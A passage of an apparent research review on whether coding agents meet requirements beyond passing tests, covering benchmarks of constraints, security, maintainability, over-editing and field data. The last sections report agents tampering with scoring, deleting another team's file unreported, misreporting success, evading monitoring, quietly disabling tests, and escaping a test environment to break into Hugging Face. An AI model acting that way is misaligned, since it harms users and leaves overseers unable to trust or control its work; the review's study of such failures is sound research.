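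None of these experiments adds or removes a reward for maintainability or for avoiding rare failures, so predictions about those depend on the theory. Whether code stays tidy should depend on the length of the task and on whether the reward penalises extra steps. A safeguard against a rare failure almost never helps to pass a test, so if it takes effort, the model keeps adding it mostly out of habit. Habit may give little protection, because in the run that penalised departures from the starting model, the penalty delayed the exploits by only 11 training steps.

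## Tests of finished agents on requirements beyond function

The training experiments mostly used small models and varied one or two requirements. Researchers can also test the larger agents that companies have already trained, by checking whether work that passes functional tests also meets other requirements. But they can't control how companies trained them, and companies rarely disclose the rewards, so when an agent's work falls short, the cause could be the reward, the code the model learned from, or limited ability.

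### Constraints from code review

Human reviewers often ask for changes to a patch that already works. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned such requests into tests in *SWE-Gate*. They collected review comments from established Python projects and had a language model split them into single requests. They discarded requests about documentation, naming or formatting, and any that were too vague to test. For each remaining request, an AI agent looked for a suitable place in another repository, inserted a bug there, and wrote one test for the repair and another for the reviewer's constraint. This produced 303 tasks in 75 repositories, and people inspected every task.

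One task asks for an error when a user exports a table containing an unsupported data type, with the constraint that the error message must name the type. Every task comes with two reference repairs, one that passes only the functional test and one that also passes the constraint's test, so a working repair can break the constraint but doesn't have to.

In the main runs, agents received the constraint in writing along with the bug report. They still broke it in 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests (34%). He and colleagues also ran every task without showing the constraint:

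| Model | Working repairs, constraint shown | Broke it when shown | Broke it when not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 53.6% | 79.2% |
| All four | 644 | 34.3% | 49.0% |

Stating the constraint cut the violation rate by about 15 percentage points, to 34%, so missing instructions explain only part of the problem.

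Stating the constraint also seems to have made the tasks harder, since the number of working repairs fell from 706 to 644. But GPT-5.5 produced only two fewer working repairs, and 29.5% of them still broke the constraint, so the added difficulty is a poor explanation for those violations. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

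The 34% does not estimate how often agents ignore ordinary review comments. He and colleagues kept only constraints that a natural, working repair could break, which raises the rate. They also left out most requests about readability, which an agent might ignore more often or less often than the rest.

Compliance varied with the type of constraint. These are the shares of working repairs that met a stated constraint, for the three stronger models:

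| Constraint | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a missing value differently from an empty one | 81.6% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| Performance or structure | 71.0% | 78.6% | 74.2% |
| All constraints | 70.5% | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| Release resources properly | 62.5% | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Cover cases beyond the reported one | 63.0% | 46.3% | 53.5% |

Agents did worst when the constraint reached beyond the place where the bug appeared, which gives some support to the idea that cross-cutting requirements are easy to miss. However, agents met performance constraints at least as often as average, so these results don't fit a simple split between functional and non-functional requirements. The categories overlap, and only 19 tasks concern releasing resources.

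### Older and newer models on the same bugs

If rewards leave out security and maintainability, newer models might fix more bugs without writing more secure or maintainable code. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, had three models patch real software issues and examined the patches for security, maintainability and efficiency. They found that asking for these qualities in the prompt had unstable effects.

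A follow-up by Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared two generations of models on 300 bugs from Python projects. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 133 of them and the older Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 108. DeepSeek V3.2 fixed 133 and the older DeepSeek R1 fixed 79. Because the newer and older models fixed different sets of bugs, the main comparison covers only the bugs that both models in a family fixed (71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek).

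The team checked each patch with CodeQL, which looks for code patterns linked to security and other problems, and CodeScene, which scores how easy code is to maintain. They also ran the tests five times to measure processor time and memory use.

There was no consistent improvement. CodeQL gave both patches the same result for 66 of the 71 bugs in the Claude comparison and 52 of the 56 in the DeepSeek comparison. Opus 4.6 typically used 0.7% more processor time and 2% more memory than Sonnet 4. V3.2 used 0.2% more memory than R1, with no clear difference in processor time. The memory differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

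This is weak evidence that quality has stagnated. Only five Claude pairs differed under CodeQL, and even if the newer model had done better in all five, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The patches were also tiny. Half of those from Opus 4.6 changed three lines or fewer, which leaves little room for bad code. Five runs of a test suite are also too few to detect most rare failures.

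The models' patches also did not look clearly worse than the developers' reference patches. CodeQL found more problems after the patch than before it for 5% to 15% of the models' patches, depending on the model, and for 50.5% of the reference patches. CodeScene reported a decline in quality for 16% to 26% of the models' patches and 19.6% of the reference patches. Median processor time was about six seconds for both. CodeQL can count a problem as new when a patch only moves the code that contains it, so the 50.5% figure doesn't show that developers wrote worse patches. The difference between the two tools' results shows that judgments of quality can depend heavily on the tool used.

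### Thirteen current models

Kadam followed the review of quality studies with new experiments, including a comparison of 13 models available in October 2026. The models wrote short programs without any special request for quality. Kadam measured their general coding ability on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which the models could not have seen in training. Six of the 13 show the pattern:

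| Model | Contest problems solved | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Working, secure back-end programs | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 21.4 | 58.5% | 78.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 21.1 | 56.2% | 80.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5% | 23.5 | 50.7% | 77.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.1% | 26.1 | 40.4% | 76.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 26.5 | 33.0% | 78.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 29.2 | 26.4% | 79.4 |

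More capable models wrote code with fewer warnings and fewer security holes, but their code was no faster. Across all 13 models, contest results had a correlation of −0.96 with maintainability warnings but only 0.22 with the efficiency score, which is based on how many processor instructions a program needs. The correlations are similar without the three weakest models, at −0.93 and 0.20.

These results count against the simple claim that qualities stagnate when nobody rewards them. If companies trained these models mainly on whether code works, maintainability and security improved anyway. That could happen because a model that is better at analysing code is also better at detecting its dangers, or because work on function and work on these other qualities help each other, as in the multitask model.

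The companies may also have rewarded both qualities without saying so. The models differ in size and training data as well as in their rewards, so comparing them can't show what reinforcement learning did to any one of them.

#### Speed on request

Efficiency is a better candidate for an omission. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B had the same efficiency score on ordinary programming tasks. Kadam also ran the models on two benchmarks where the task is to make existing software faster. On GSO, Claude matched an expert's improvement in 21.2% of tasks and Gemma in 3.8%. On SWE-fficiency, Claude's speedup was 54% as large as the expert's, and Gemma's was 9%.

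So the stronger model is much better at optimising code but doesn't appear to use that skill unless asked. Training could produce this behaviour if it rewarded speed only when speed was the task, much as the published rewards for software do. The difference could also come from the tasks themselves, since the ordinary ones were short programs, which may offer few chances to save time, while the optimisation tasks came from whole repositories.

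#### Asking for quality and measuring it

In a more detailed test of four models, a general instruction to write good code increased maintainability warnings for all four when the model had only one try. Showing the model its warnings and asking for corrections removed 61% to 64% of them, but a model judge rated the corrected code lower than code picked from four ordinary attempts. Fine-tuned models, including some trained by reinforcement learning, also produced fewer warnings than picking from four attempts did, with little change in the judge's ratings.

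A reward that counts warnings might therefore reduce them without making the code much easier to maintain. The judge is also imperfect, but its ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of three software engineers.

### Working but insecure code

The largest gap in Kadam's comparison came from SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real repositories with separate tests for function and security. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores, assuming that every patch that passed the security tests also worked.

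| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Working but insecure | Insecure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 56.5% | 38.1% | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.2% | 50.1% | 40.1% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 47.7% | 43.6% | 48% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.6% | 27.3% | 39.2% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.6% | 4.9% | 24.7% | 83% |

The leading models produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. Whether security improves with capability depends on the measure. A working patch from Opus 5.5 was half as likely to be insecure as one from gpt-oss-120b, but Opus 5.5 produced more working but insecure patches because far more of its patches worked. A team that accepts whatever passes its functional tests could therefore end up with more vulnerabilities after switching to the more capable model.

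A functional test suite would reward all of these insecure patches, so the gap roughly measures what such a reward would miss on these tasks, whatever reward the companies used. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because SusVibes consists of tasks where security matters.

According to Kadam, the original SusVibes study found that most working solutions were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. As in SWE-Gate, agents often failed to meet a requirement they had been told about.

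The gap was much smaller on FrontierCode, which scores patches for both correctness and code quality. Counting quality lowered the leading models' scores by only 1 to 8 points. Agents may be better at writing clean code than secure code, or the scoring rules for quality may be easier to satisfy than a security test.

### When agents build on their own work

A reward for one task leaves out any difficulty the solution creates for the next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this effect in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They assembled 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier work. The task, the agent and the hidden tests stayed the same, so a consistent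 difference in the results must come from the starting code.

Five coding systems, each with two language models, produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first change, where both versions start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction.

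A maintainer also wants everything that worked before to keep working. By that stricter standard, the gap was 14 points, but it came entirely from cases where the agent's earlier code already failed a test:

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
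| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agent's earlier code passed its tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. This held after Pan and colleagues removed tasks that the earlier work had already completed. The losses therefore came mostly from functional mistakes, since working code that was hard to extend should have produced a loss in the last row.

Most of the starting code contained such mistakes. Often the agent had never completed the earlier task, and it couldn't see the tests that would have revealed this. A team with a good test suite would probably reject that work before anyone built on it, so the 14-point gap may overstate the harm in practice.

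Agents also broke working code. Starting from the developers' code, which passed every earlier test, they completed the new task about 46% of the time, but they completed it and kept the earlier tests passing only 34% of the time. About a quarter of the successful changes therefore broke at least one earlier test. Many training environments already penalise these failures by running the old tests as part of the reward.

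#### Why messy code may have gone undetected

The experiment covers at most two inherited changes, and the typical reference patch changed only 17 lines. Messy code may become a problem only after more or larger changes. The next programmer was also always an AI agent. Human maintainers, whom METR has studied, may find the same code harder to work with.

In one case, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the current task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the file-wide replacement, and eight of ten tests then failed in the agent's version. The failure is partly an artefact of the experiment, because somebody writing new code for the agent's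 version could have noticed that `xrange` was missing. But the agent had still left a file-wide requirement unmet, and two rounds of tests did not detect it.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether properties of working code, including its size and complexity, predicted trouble on the next task. None was clearly linked to failure, although simpler code was linked to more cases in which the agent succeeded only when it started from its own version. There were only 36 failures, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

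#### Longer sequences

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tracks code structure over more steps. Agents write a program and then repeatedly extend it to meet new requirements, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. The tests cover only the program's outward behaviour, so the agents make their own design decisions. The benchmark measures verbosity (the share of code that is redundant) and structural erosion (which rises as complexity becomes concentrated in a few places).

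Both measures got worse as agents extended their programs, and they rose faster than in a sample of Python projects maintained by people. Instructing agents to write better code improved their initial code, but it then deteriorated just as quickly. The best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no agent completed a whole problem.

These results date from March 2026, and newer models do better. In Kadam's October comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 had an erosion score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and gpt-oss-120b had 0.57. Across the 13 models, more capable agents had lower erosion.

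*SlopCodeBench* measures the state of the code, while Pan and colleagues measured whether that state made the next task harder. Code can become more redundant for several steps before an agent fails because of it, and neither study shows how long that takes.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger tasks, with 98 development goals drawn from seven repositories. Agents that scored over 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% when they had to keep building on their own work. They kept adding features at a steady rate, but their new changes broke old ones, and the errors accumulated until progress stalled. Without a matching run that starts from the developers' code, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from harder tasks and how much from inherited problems. The pattern agrees with the main result from Pan and colleagues, that broken function is the most visible problem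 passed on to later tasks.

### Reward, training data or ability

Language models wrote insecure code before the current wave of reinforcement learning. Kadam cites a study by Pearce and colleagues of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant whose model had learned mainly by predicting public code. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote for security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. Asare and colleagues gave Copilot situations in which human developers had once introduced a vulnerability, and it reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix. The model could have learned these failures from people, so test-based rewards aren't needed to explain them.

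A reward that ignores security would not correct such habits, so training data and an incomplete reward can both contribute to the same failure.

Limited ability is a more convincing explanation for the weakest models, which often fail to produce working code at all, than for the leading ones. GPT-5.5 solved about as many SWE-Gate tasks with the constraint as without it, but its solutions often violated the constraint. Still, a model can be good at repairing bugs and poor at recognising a particular vulnerability, so a high functional score doesn't prove that it could have met the other requirement.

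Companies could narrow down the causes by testing versions of the same model saved before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose the later version solves many more SusVibes tasks, but a larger share of its working patches is insecure. Reinforcement learning would be the likely cause, because both versions have the same original training data and a loss of general ability would not explain the rise in working code. Retraining with security added to the reward would then show whether leaving it out was responsible.

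## What maintainers and field data show about agents' work

SWE-Gate turned selected review comments into tests, but a real reviewer can object to anything about a patch, including that it breaks an unwritten convention. Maintainers' decisions therefore cover requirements missing from both the task description and an auditor's list. Records from working projects also show what happened after people accepted a change.

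### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from models.

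METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automated score on average. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

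The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a sampling error of about 13 points either way, which METR's margins of error don't include. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and grow to about 30 if it were 81%. In both cases, tests would still accept more than maintainers do.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those tasks. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found overly strict tests far more often, but neither sample was random, so it is uncertain how often the tests reject valid patches.

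#### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Some of the rejected patches had functional failures that the tests had missed, as expected from the audits of graders.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from one Claude model to the next. They accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 had few additional patches accepted. Mostly, attempts that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

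More complaints about quality can mean that patches have improved, because a badly written patch that also doesn't work counts as a functional failure. Its style becomes the main objection only once the code works.

METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but this is weak evidence because the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

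Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after review. METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study therefore measures what agents leave out when nobody asks for it, and doesn't show that they can't do it. The results are also dated, and the gap was much smaller for the leading models in Kadam's later tests.

The maintainers' verdicts provide little evidence about some kinds of requirement. The original patches changed about 17 lines on average, and the maintainers had no automated checks to run. A reader can see a badly named function in a patch that size, but would have trouble spotting a failure that happens once in a million runs.

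### Code that the tests do not need

A patch can also contain things the tests don't measure. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) split patches into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They did this for successful patches written by 18 models, 6,728 from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, and for the developers' own patches.

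By size, the agents' patches looked bloated. On SWE-bench Verified the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, with only 21% in code. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are larger, code made up 58%. In the average patch, this share of the code blocks was unneeded:

| Benchmark | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
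| SWE-bench Verified | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| DeepSWE | 20.3% | 21.5% |

The result for developers matters most here because undoing part of a known good patch and rerunning the grader is close to a direct check for what the grader omits. For 33% of the developers' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, pooled across patches, the tests still passed when the block was removed. The average per patch is lower because longer patches have a larger unneeded share. A stricter check, which also compared how the program behaved, found only 3% unneeded. So about three in ten blocks seem to do something that the tests don't measure, and removing one wouldn't change a reward based on those tests. A block isn't the same as a requirement, though, and two blocks that back each other up can each look unneeded while the other is still there.

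Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the unneeded blocks they could probe in the agents' code changed the program's behaviour, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to the tested ones. A careful maintainer might want an extra error check or find it an unwelcome surprise, and the tests don't show which. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of unneeded code as an upper limit on how much is really excess.

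Whether agents over-edit more than people depends on the check used. On SWE-bench Verified, agents did 2.3 points better than developers by the tests alone, but 4.5 points worse by a stricter check that takes the developers' patch as its standard for behaviour. That standard presumably favours the developers.

Goel and colleagues also tried pruning 2,495 patches automatically, using a program that removed any block of code if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. The program removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the pruned patches then failed the task's hidden tests. Most of the wrongly removed code handled cases that no available test covered. A reward that combined the available tests with a bonus for short patches would similarly push an agent to leave out such code.

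Agents also do some work that these graders ignore. SWE-bench restores the original test files before grading, so an agent's own tests add nothing directly to its score, yet 81.5% of patches edited a test file. When researchers planted small bugs in the code, the tests that agents had added or strengthened caught 23% of the bugs that the task's tests missed. Agents therefore don't always drop what a grader leaves out, although writing a test can help an agent get the fix right, and companies may have rewarded the habit in training.

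### Projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks cover one change at a time, while warnings and complexity build up over months. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They identified them from the settings files that Cursor users can add to a repository. To remove trends that affected all projects, they compared each project's change after adoption with the change over the same months in similar projects that hadn't adopted Cursor.

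In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain was gone after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. Code duplication did not clearly change.

Much of the rise came from having more code. After adjustment for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The warning count combines reliability, maintainability and security, so it doesn't show whether security got worse.

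He et al. suggest that models may write overcomplicated code because training prioritizes passing tests over readability. This fits the theory that reward signals omit some requirements, but the researchers couldn't test it because they didn't know which models each project used or how those models were trained. They also caution that complexity measures were designed for human-written code.

Work slowed after complexity and warnings increased, though the researchers estimate that neither rose enough to cancel the gain in speed. They think some developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The models were also from 2024 and 2025.

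### A company that doubled its output

Some of the same researchers later studied a business software firm's internal records in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

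The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise. The researchers estimate that as developers used more AI, these reverts grew 1.4-fold per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Developers also didn't make unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after their AI-written changes. Bug fixes in general grew 2.6-fold, faster than other work, but the records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

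These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They don't contradict the Cursor study, which measured complexity and warnings rather than reverts. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, is more direct counterevidence. It found no loss of maintainability when developers extended code that others had written with AI help.

#### When people revert a change

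A team usually reverts a change when something goes wrong soon afterwards, somebody can trace the problem to that change, and undoing it is easier than repairing it. A broken feature often meets all three conditions, but violations of the requirements that rewards seem most likely to omit often don't.

Code that is hard to maintain doesn't fail at a particular moment. If a thousand changes each slow later work slightly, no single change stands out as the one to undo. A security hole can stay hidden for months, and by then other code may depend on the change that introduced it, so the team fixes the hole instead of undoing the change. A page that ignores the company's usual error format may eventually annoy someone, but hardly anyone would remove the page for that reason.

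Rare failures are also likely to come too late to affect early revert rates. Suppose a change introduces a bug that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure on any given day. The chance of a failure is about 0.14% within two weeks and about 3.6% within a year. A company that accepted 1,000 such changes would expect only one or two of them to fail within two weeks of going live, which would barely change its revert rate.

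He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They also found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only by a statistically unclear 12% in older ones. Much of the extra code was therefore in young repositories, where poor structure has had less time to cause trouble.

Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it, and people at the company were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

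Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Maintainers can enforce an unwritten convention only on changes they read, so they may now be raising objections like those METR collected on a shrinking share of agents' work.

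### Crossing boundaries

Some rules apply to agents across tasks, such as leaving other people's files alone and not using access they weren't given. Violations are usually too rare to study by waiting for them, so testers build tasks in which breaking a rule is a convenient shortcut.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing measurements of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

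The rates below come from Gray Swan's tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
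| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates come from chosen scenarios, so everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat. Even at the lowest rate, a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1,000 tasks like these every day would see about eight cases of cheating daily.

A model's cheating rate also depends on the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when asked. The tests took place in July, before GPT-6.2 came out. The same month, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

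#### Reports from everyday use

Records of real work are messier than tests, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports rates from 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some merged changes without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. These last agents understood the requirement, so clearer instructions might not have helped.

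Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model labelled them, and nobody has verified the events. The model put 622 under destructive actions, 237 under unauthorised access and only 45 under tampering with tests. It rated about 79% of the incidents as doing little or no lasting damage, and 121 as irreversible or critical.

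The mix of cases in the collection probably reflects what users notice as much as what agents do, since people notice missing files sooner than a weakened test. Like the catalogues of specification gaming, the collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate. METR's smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 44 in total. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and deceived somebody about it.

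An incomplete reward could plausibly produce destructive behaviour. Coding agents often train in an isolated copy of a project that exists only for one attempt. Deleting a file there harms no one, and it doesn't lower the agent's reward unless the grader checks for it. Over thousands of such attempts, an agent could learn to delete whatever is in its way. None of these incident reports shows that this happened, and an agent that misjudged which files mattered would cause the same damage.

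### Whether training explains the differences between models

Gray Swan's results range from 0.8% to 62.8%, which is far too wide to be chance. The seven best-ranked models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies don't disclose enough about their rewards for outsiders to tell whether these two penalise cheating in training and the others don't.

Training can affect how models behave. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar warning about Gray Swan's results. But neither shows why one company's models cheat less than another's.

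Differences between companies' policies can't be the whole explanation, because Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The Gemini Flash models also did badly in the study of unneeded edits. Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash were the only ones of the 18 models that left significantly more unneeded code than developers on SWE-bench Verified. Poor results on two such different measures could come from how Google trained the Flash models, or from compromises made to keep them fast and cheap.

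Coding ability doesn't explain the unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of tasks and left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. Small model size doesn't seem to be enough to cause the problem either, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is also small and showed no clear difference from developers.

The companies' ranking also changes with the requirement. In METR's study, OpenAI's GPT-5 was behind Anthropic's models on code quality, while OpenAI's newer models are ahead of Anthropic's on Gray Swan's test. The models are from different generations, so this is only a hint, but it is consistent with companies improving particular kinds of behaviour as they find ways to measure them.

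Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn the answers. Companies can still train on the same type of scenario, which would be useful if it made agents more careful in general. If it only taught them to avoid familiar kinds of cheating, their scores would improve just as much, but they would still cheat in ways that nobody had built a test for.
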